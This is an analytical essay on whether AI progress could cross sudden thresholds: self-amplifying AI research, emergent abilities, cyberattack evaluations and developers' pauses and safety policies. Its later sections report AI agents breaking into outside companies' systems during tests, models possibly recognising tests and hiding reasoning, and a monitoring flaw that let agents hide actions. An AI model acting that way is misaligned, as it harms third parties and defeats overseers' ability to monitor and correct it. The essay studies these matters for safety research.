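The most direct objection to self-amplification is that ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review by 22 researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies, describes an analysis of three areas of AI research that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency would double the research workforce, so the other two terms in Cunningham and colleagues' product would multiply to one. Self-amplification would then require a return above one, and these estimates meet that condition. If the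 return stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years. However, the data behind the estimates are limited, and the condition that nothing else gets in the way is demanding.

A shortage of computing power could keep AI research from amplifying itself, because an automated workforce may have thousands of ideas and too few computers to test them on. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Computing power would limit research less if small experiments predict what will work in large models, and researchers already extrapolate from very small ones. Nobody has settled whether small experiments are enough.

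Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals computing power T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality. If T is 10, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising algorithm quality further to 1,000 adds nothing. Algorithmic progress has in fact been faster for large models than for small ones. One reply is that laboratories looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power each year, and that they might find different algorithms if it stopped growing.

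A third difficulty is that many researchers working at once may be less useful than a few working for longer. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional argument, which predicts an explosion if algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. But that history comes from research teams that grew over years, whereas an automated workforce could multiply in weeks.

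In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 90% of a project can be split among any number of workers and 10% can't, ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one, 100 workers about nine times as fast, and no number of workers more than ten times as fast. Lambert thinks the part that can't be split will be the judgement of the best few researchers and the time their experiments take. Thousands of copies of similar models would also tend to suggest similar ideas.

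He adds that AI is good at improving one measurable score, while a leading model has to do well on many at once, and that people decide how companies divide money and computers. He therefore expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which AI becomes central to research but friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential.

Amdahl's law gives a fixed limit only if the indivisible part stays the same size. If AI learned to do nine tenths of what now needs the best researchers, the limit in the example would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Whether automation will advance that quickly is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

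Some models assume the difficulty away. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. The paper distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. More copies of a weak system improve only the second. This supports Lambert's doubts about sheer numbers but leaves open how quickly the share of tasks will grow.

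Acceleration may also be real but temporary. Suppose that running a model requires two steps with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by 45%, and making it 100 times cheaper reduces it by 49.5%. Overall efficiency cannot more than double until AI also improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think acceleration is more likely in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in the wider economy.

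Training also limits how short the generation time can be. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can last three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but how much time this can save is unknown.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. The table gives the latest figures reported by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues.

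| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many, second quarter of 2026 |
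| How often Claude made a better research decision than a human | 50%, models released in 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

These are large changes, and the second is the most relevant because it covers whole pieces of research, not just code. It is also open to doubt, because Anthropic chose the categories and used its own models to rate the work. The company also has an interest in how capable its products appear, though an inflated figure would make its research look more dangerous as well as more advanced.

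Automating one part of a project also has a limited effect on its overall speed. If writing code took up 30% of a project and AI reduced that time to nothing, the project would finish only 1.4 times as fast. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest model, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

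None of these figures estimates R_AI. The share of research that AI led grew 26-fold between March and August 2026, but we can't tell from the published numbers whether each new model speeds up the next by more than the last one did. The gamma-ray detectors at Mayak had the same limitation.

### How much to trust the theory

The successful threshold theories met three conditions, and AI research most clearly meets the one that requires an equation for the critical value. Cunningham et al. and Burtsev independently derived closely related versions of this equation, both with a critical value of one. The equation alone is not very informative, because any process in which gains produce further gains has a critical value of one. Whether AI research can reach that value depends on the equation's constants.

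The control parameter, R_AI, is harder to measure than a mass of uranium, which a worker can weigh, because it combines three quantities that nobody has measured separately. The constants are the weakest part of the theory. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much capability adds to research effort, and no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers. The threshold of 15% per point could be 7% or 42%, depending on which published estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

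The theory has much stronger evidence behind it than Szilard's idea of a chain reaction had in 1934, because AI systems already contribute to AI research, while Szilard knew of no element that could sustain a chain reaction. The evidence is weaker than what Frisch and Peierls had in 1940, when they could rely on two measurements showing that fission released more than two neutrons. Nobody yet has equally good evidence that R_AI can exceed one. The theory is a good reason to measure the feedback, but it doesn't justify naming a date or a level of capability at which AI research will become self-amplifying.

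### Measurements that would show an approach

Researchers can use the equations to measure the constants below the threshold. In Burtsev's model, a steady extra push to research raises capability by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − R_AI), the same formula that applies to a neutron source in a subcritical vessel. A laboratory can also estimate the factors whose product is R_AI for each new AI model.

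The most useful measurement would come from a randomised trial in which a company gives some research teams its new model and others the previous one, then compares their progress on real training problems. Dividing the difference in progress by the gain in ECI points would give the number that Cunningham and colleagues lack. Surveys are a poor substitute because people tend to misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

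Several other figures would narrow the estimate:

- Companies could publish how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, and how fast each part is growing.
- They could report what fraction of the improvements that AI proposes end up in the next model, which is close to Burtsev's χ.
- They could report generation times, as Ord recommends, especially for initial training and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

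Regulators would need figures from several companies, because improvements that spread between them could make the whole industry self-amplifying even if each company's own figures stayed below one.

The choice of measure also matters. METR's time horizon, a widely used score, is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Ord explains that it can rise to infinity if a system becomes perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the system still lacks other abilities, such as creativity. A sharp rise in the score could therefore look like an explosion when the system has only become reliable at those kinds of task.

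If trials put the product at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for three successive models, a straight line through those values would reach 1 four models after the third. Ord warns that such measurements can't show how far an acceleration would go, because that depends on conditions that nobody has reached. The product could also reach 1 sooner than the line predicts. If a company stopped reviewing AI-written changes one by one and let them pass straight into the next model, χ could rise in a single step, much as k did at Wood River Junction.

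## Whether AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Even if AI research never becomes self-amplifying, a model could gain an ability just by being larger than earlier ones. Here the control parameter is the model's scale, which researchers usually measure by the amount of computation used to train it, and the state variable is its score on some task. If smaller models all score near zero, researchers may be unable to predict from those scores what a larger one will do.

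*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), where the score jumped. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design, later did better than guessing.

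Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way answers are scored often creates the apparent jump in ability. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a test of 100 sums, a model with p = 0.3 would probably score zero.

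More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far GPT-3's answers were from the correct ones, its arithmetic improved smoothly as the model grew. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on the original all-or-nothing score.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not claim that abilities can never appear abruptly. All-or-nothing scores are sometimes the ones that matter, because a payment with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. When a hazard requires complete success, its consequences jump even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. Scores that give partial credit can warn of the jump by tracking that improvement.

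### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, the models gave the right answers steadily higher probability as they grew, while their scores stayed near chance. But these gains did not let the researchers predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

Some jumps remain when researchers score performance differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, on two sets of exam questions, the probability a model gave to the correct choice also began to climb abruptly once the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in a small model even with continuous internal measures.

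*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives the clearest example of a threshold. A transformer, the usual design for language models, processes text in a series of layers. The paper describes a retrieval problem that no transformer can solve without a minimum number of layers, regardless of how the answers are scored. The minimum rises with the problem's difficulty, so models with fewer layers should succeed on easier versions first.

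### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers can use smaller models to predict a larger model's general error in predicting text, known as its loss, quite accurately, but its score on a particular task is much harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Only some of the other 28 showed sudden breakthroughs. On the rest, scores got worse, wandered or showed no trend. Details of the test also mattered, as one set of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another.

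*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does better by making the test easier in small steps, giving models part of a worked solution, for example with half the words hidden. Without help, models scored near zero on a set of school mathematics problems until their training used about a tenth of the largest model's computing. With half the solution visible, models with about a ten-thousandth of that computing scored above 7%.

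More help and more computing had similar effects, so one could be traded for the other. Suppose that half a solution is worth a 30-fold increase in training. A small model that scores 8% with the hint then suggests that a model 30 times as large would score about 8% without it. The fitted formula combines the two:

score = lowest + (highest − lowest) × S(a × scale + b × hint + c)

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and scale is the logarithm of model size or of the amount of computing used in training. The fit also includes a floor on the predicted score. Setting the hint to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

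In the most detailed experiment, a stronger model that had seen the solutions gave hints that influenced each word of the answer. The formula used results from models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's training, and it predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

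Like the neutron source in a subcritical vessel, a hint produces a signal where there would otherwise be almost none. But the method needs a worked solution for each problem, and few public families of models are suitable for checking it. Van Adrichem and colleagues have tried it only on questions that a model answers in one go, and they have not tested it on dangerous abilities. Someone also has to think of an ability before anyone can write hints for it.

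### The arithmetic of long tasks

The effect calculated for five-digit sums is larger in tasks with many steps. If an AI system completes each step of a 100-step task with probability p, and any failure ends the attempt, it finishes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.6% |
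| 0.99 | 63 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 95 | 90% |

Counting only finished tasks shows almost no progress across the first two rows, although the error rate halves. At 0.95, ten attempts would all fail about 94% of the time. The average number of steps doubles between those rows, so it gives much better warning.

If a system completes each step with probability p on a task with no fixed end, it takes an average of 1/(1 − p) steps up to and including its first failure. The same formula gives the average length of a subcritical chain of fissions, but p can't exceed one, so the system never crosses into runaway growth. The system finishes tasks of about 0.69/(1 − p) steps half the time, and this length doubles whenever the error rate, 1 − p, halves. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, task length therefore grows exponentially.

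The steps in a real task differ in difficulty, and an AI system may notice a mistake and try again. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time if it repaired none of its mistakes, and 61% of the time if it repaired half of them. Reliability per step should therefore count repaired mistakes as successes.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026,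 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, an average of 16 completed steps would imply a reliability of about 95.3% per step and a 22% chance of finishing. Ten failures in a row would happen about 9% of the time. An average of 22 implies 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of finishing, which fits 3 successes in 10 reasonably well. Six successes in 10 correspond to about 98.4% per step. On this assumption, the error rate per step fell from 4.7% to 2.4% and then to 1.6%, while completions rose from none to 6 in 10.

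Partial progress therefore gave warning. An analyst who knew only the average of 16 steps could have calculated that halving the error rate would raise the chance of finishing to nearly half. But the average would also have been 16 if every attempt had stopped at the same difficult step halfway through, with no chance of finishing. Analysts need to see where each attempt stopped to tell these cases apart. The problem did arise on AISI's other simulated network, where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck partway and never finished, while the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

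The steps made it easier to predict what was coming than when it would come. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. They also succeeded at nearly all of AISI's longest separate tasks, so those tasks no longer measure further gains well.

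AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence about small, poorly protected networks, but AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones.

### Sudden changes during training

Abilities can also appear abruptly while a single model trains, with training time as the control parameter. In grokking, a small neural network first memorises its training examples, scoring nearly perfectly on them but no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, it quickly learns to solve new ones too.

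*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) proposes the commutator defect, a geometric quantity, as a warning sign because it spikes to about ten times its early level before grokking. At low learning rates, the spike came within the first 3% to 5% of training.

Other warnings of this kind have failed stricter tests. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used 466 grokking runs and also counted alarms in runs where the ability never appeared. In one group of runs, no method could keep false alarms below 5%. One signal seemed to appear 34,200 training steps before the ability, but it failed when Howe tested it on new runs under rules fixed in advance. As with the Atlantic current, a signal is of little use until someone has measured how often it appears when no change follows.

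Howe had more success with small language models, studying their ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. This ability depends on a simpler internal component that looks back at the previous word or word fragment. In 30 models that were identical except for their random starting points, the component appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training run. The models' early progress at the task was unrelated to when the ability appeared, and the loss curve showed signs of it only about 50 steps ahead.

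Howe's rule is that the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the component appears, so if the component appears at step 5,000, the ability should arrive near step 5,950. The rule passed a test at a learning rate that Howe had not used before. In published training snapshots of larger models from three families, the component also forms before the ability.

The component alone could give false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking back one word was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not gain the copying ability. The component appeared in all ten. Counting a warning only when copying had also improved slightly removed the false alarms.

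This is one researcher's preprint about one ability in small models, and Howe says it does not establish that the method works for the most advanced systems. For most worrying abilities, nobody knows which internal component comes first. Companies also train each of their largest models only once, so they have no comparison runs in which the ability is blocked.

### Human and chimpanzee brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from biology that intelligence has at least one threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. The main difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, yet humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not.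 Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a modest increase in the same kind of hardware can produce a very large gap in ability, and that the same could happen with AI. They compare this to a neutron multiplication factor that moves smoothly from just below one to just above it.

The strongest objection is that much of the gap may come from language and accumulated knowledge. People with brains of about modern size lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a city, so brain size can't by itself explain spaceflight. Passing on what they learned let each generation start from the last one's knowledge. AI systems learn from that accumulated knowledge during training, so they may have no equivalent step left. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, noting that AI had some knowledge of language and science from the start.

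They reply that the human threshold may have required several abilities to become good enough together, and that AI may still lack one, such as long-term memory. This is possible, but they name no quantity that could be measured below the threshold. Size alone is a poor candidate, because by their own figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in four years. That equals five or six successive increases, each proportionally as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. The comparison suggests that thresholds in intelligence are possible, but not where one might lie for AI.

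### Which jumps give no warning

Testers are most likely to detect early signs of an ability when it consists of many steps they can score separately, or when they can give the model worked solutions as hints. An ability can appear without warning if the model fails at one essential step, because the model's score stays at zero even as it improves at the other steps. This can also happen if the ability depends on an internal component that nobody has identified.

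Many jumps may go unnoticed only because nobody measured the right thing in time. Wei and colleagues pointed out that models can do many tasks developers did not explicitly train them for, so nobody has a full list of tasks to test. Testing only when a company releases a new model can also miss changes. Mythos Preview's completion rate, for example, doubled between two versions of the same model.

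Hints could help researchers find a step that blocks models on a long task. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model continue from there. In a 32-step task, a model with 95.3% reliability at every step would finish about 47% of the time if it started halfway. If it almost never finished from there, the second half would probably contain a difficult step, and starting the model at later points would show where. Such tests are expensive, since van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one full attempt at AISI's simulated attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with recent models. But they would let researchers measure performance on the second half of a task before any model could reach it unaided.

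## Whether human control of each training step makes AI different

Tests like these are useful only if someone can act on the results before the next model arrives. AI developers seem better placed to do this than anyone watching an ocean current, because they build the system themselves. This suggests an argument that past threshold disasters are a poor guide to AI:

1. Developers decide when to train a more capable model and how large the step will be.
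2. They can test each model before they train the next.
3. If a test reveals danger, they can stop or return to an earlier model.
4. Earthquakes, germs and ocean currents give nobody these options.

If all four premises hold, a developer need never cross a dangerous threshold by accident. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they will hold it back after a worrying sign, rather than being fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it or how he would find out that he was wrong.

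### Cases in which people chose each step

People also chose the steps in several of the disasters described earlier. Workers at Tokaimura decided on every pour, ministers set the cod quotas, and people emit the carbon dioxide that warms the oceans. Specialists were in charge when most of the criticality accidents happened. Choosing the step protects people only if they know roughly how far away the threshold is and can respond in time. They stay below it when

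distance to the threshold > size of the step + speed × time to notice and respond

The last term is how far the control parameter keeps moving while people detect the problem and respond. At Tokaimura the problem was the step, because the seventh pour was larger than the remaining distance to the threshold, which nobody had measured. For the cod the problem was the last term, because boats kept overfishing for years while scientists overestimated the stock. For carbon dioxide the last term is large even if governments act at once, because past emissions can keep raising the temperature.

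The formula leaves out reversibility, which determines how much harm a mistake does. Whether human control of each training step makes AI different therefore depends on how large each step is relative to the distance to the threshold, whether people measure between steps, how long they have to respond, and whether anyone can undo a crossing.

### Chicago Pile-1 and a frontier training run

Companies train leading models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Throughout pretraining, developers can track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. This is their closest equivalent to Fermi's neutron count.

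*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the typical probability rose from 37% to 40%. A model that scored 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

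Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, doesn't know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Fermi's group, by contrast, knew that the pile would go critical when the inverse count reached zero. Loss is just as easy to measure, but no theory connects a particular value to a particular danger.

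OpenAI's loss is also falling faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The cause of the acceleration affects how long it will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation. If so, the pace could slow again once the backlog is used up, but the backlog is also a reason to expect an unusually large step.

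| | Chicago Pile-1, 1942 | Frontier training run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a step | One layer, under 2% of the 57 needed | A new model, often after months of training |
| Measurement between steps | Neutron count, which points to the critical layer | Loss, which doesn't point to a particular ability |
| Time to respond | Minutes, because the reaction grew slowly | Days to months, depending on when someone notices a problem |
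| Undoing a crossing | Push the cadmium rod back in | Switch the model off, unless copies have left the company |

A developer could come closer to Fermi's method by pausing pretraining to test the model. Loss falls gradually, so a model on its way to 0.69 passes through 0.75 and 0.72, and the developer could save and test a copy at each of these values. But such a copy hasn't been through reinforcement learning, which brings out much of what a model can do, so an informative test would need further training each time.

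### What tests between steps can measure

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects to using loss to measure capabilities in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, mainly because reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. He agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his essay, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

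| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the strongest of the four. Three Claude models scored 130, 133 and 140 despite having almost identical loss. A limit on loss alone is like a rule about the mass of uranium that ignores the shape of the tank. A limit on computing power has a similar weakness. Kaplan discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit at that level would have missed them.

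Testing finished models avoids this problem, but the tests are becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When a model passes every task in a test, the result gives only a lower bound on its abilities.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark scores exaggerate AI's ability. He infers from data from inside OpenAI and Google that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, and that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. If he is right, AI may be farther from a dangerous threshold than the benchmarks suggest, but developers still can't tell from the scores how far away it is.

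Models that recognise a test are a more serious difficulty. Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour falls as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that growing awareness of being tested complicates this trend. Larger models may behave better, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested. Cod catch rates were ambiguous in the same way, because a high rate could mean many fish or a few dense groups that trawlers could find. Distinguishing these explanations for the models' scores requires evidence from outside the tests, such as records of what the models do in ordinary use.

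Developers also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Kaplan acknowledges that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning better than earlier models did. He still thinks separate monitoring models can catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if companies strengthen the monitors as the models being monitored get larger.

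### The pauses of 2026

Several companies have stopped when something went wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company tightened its security, cut off internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October.

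KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. In August, Anthropic had announced a pause of several weeks in some riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on.

In November Anthropic went further and delayed a training step before any incident. It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January,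 according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

These decisions are good evidence that companies can stop despite competition, but weaker evidence that a company would stop for as long as a real threshold required. The pauses lasted weeks, and each company judged for itself when it was ready to continue. When OpenAI announced that training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had not verified its fixes.

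Anthropic also weakened its formal commitment in February 2026, when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge with that exception would be weakest in a close race, when companies have the least time to test.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Scientific American reports that sceptics see such announcements as business strategy.

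According to the blog post, though, Anthropic probably did delay something, since it disclosed the delay in its October filing for a share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. A pause can still be useful if the company has commercial motives. The lack of outside checks matters more, because a rival that can't confirm a pause has less reason to match it.

### Harm during testing

Premise 2 assumes that testing is safe, so the danger begins with the next step. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the break-in about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible.

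KTVU lists similar cases at three other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse broke into one company during a test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper inquiry. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

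Testing an AI agent can itself cause harm because the agent has to act, whereas counting neutrons doesn't make a pile more reactive. The break-ins also show how long it can take to notice a problem. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at 0.156 a year and the company took four months to discover a problem, the loss would fall by 0.052 in the meantime, which is most of the distance between 0.76 and 0.70.

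Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If each of the three break-ins at Anthropic came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would have found none 98% of the time.

What a developer can undo depends on how far the model has travelled:

| Where the model is | What the developer can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Stop the run or restore an earlier saved copy | Anything the model did outside the test environment |
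| In use inside the company | Withdraw access | Code and ideas that the model contributed to later systems |
| Available to customers on the company's computers | Block some requests or withdraw the model | Harm that users have already caused |
| Weights published or stolen | Nothing in practice | Every copy |

Premise 3 is therefore mostly true early on and false by the last row. Once a company publishes its weights, anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall the copies. Theft can have the same result for a company that never meant to release its weights, so using a delay to protect them helps keep premise 3 true.

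### Thresholds, waiting periods and outside evaluators

The control argument gets most of its strength from rules that a company sets before it sees test results. In a developer's safety policy, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company promises to take stronger precautions. The company chooses this level, which may be above or below the one at which a model's behaviour really changes.

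One of Anthropic's thresholds covers acceleration of its own research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR staff investigated this inside Anthropic between August and October. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that they found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast this year on certain tasks, and that AI was possibly responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

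Faster progress alone is weak evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying, but the investigation is an example of people outside the developer taking measurements between steps. Its main weakness is that others can't check it. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's report, states that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

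People also disagree about the result. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it. The neutron count at Chicago Pile-1 was not open to this kind of dispute.

OpenAI's proposal instead relies on a shared measure. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to pass each one until their ability to monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he has set no first limit or date. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think limiting loss would help, but less than other proposals would, because developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be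 extremely capable yet have a high loss on ordinary text, because it gave almost no probability to words containing that letter.

Anthropic's main new rule is that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The waiting period works more like delayed neutrons than like a reactor's control rod, which is the comparison La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* makes. It spaces the generations of models further apart but leaves each model just as useful for building the next one, whereas a control rod lowers k.

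The length of the waiting period matters a great deal if development becomes very fast. If each generation improves capability by 20% and the waiting period is the only delay, a 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, which multiplies capability by about 114. A 60-day wait allows six generations, which roughly triples capability, and a 90-day wait allows four, which roughly doubles it. Training takes time too, so these are upper limits. The rule also exempts research on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

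Staged access gives developers more time to find a problem while they can still withdraw the model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from February to June, giving up a large part of a several-month lead. Outside evaluators can also find problems that a company has missed. METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Mowshowitz supports embedding evaluators in companies, but reports that they haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

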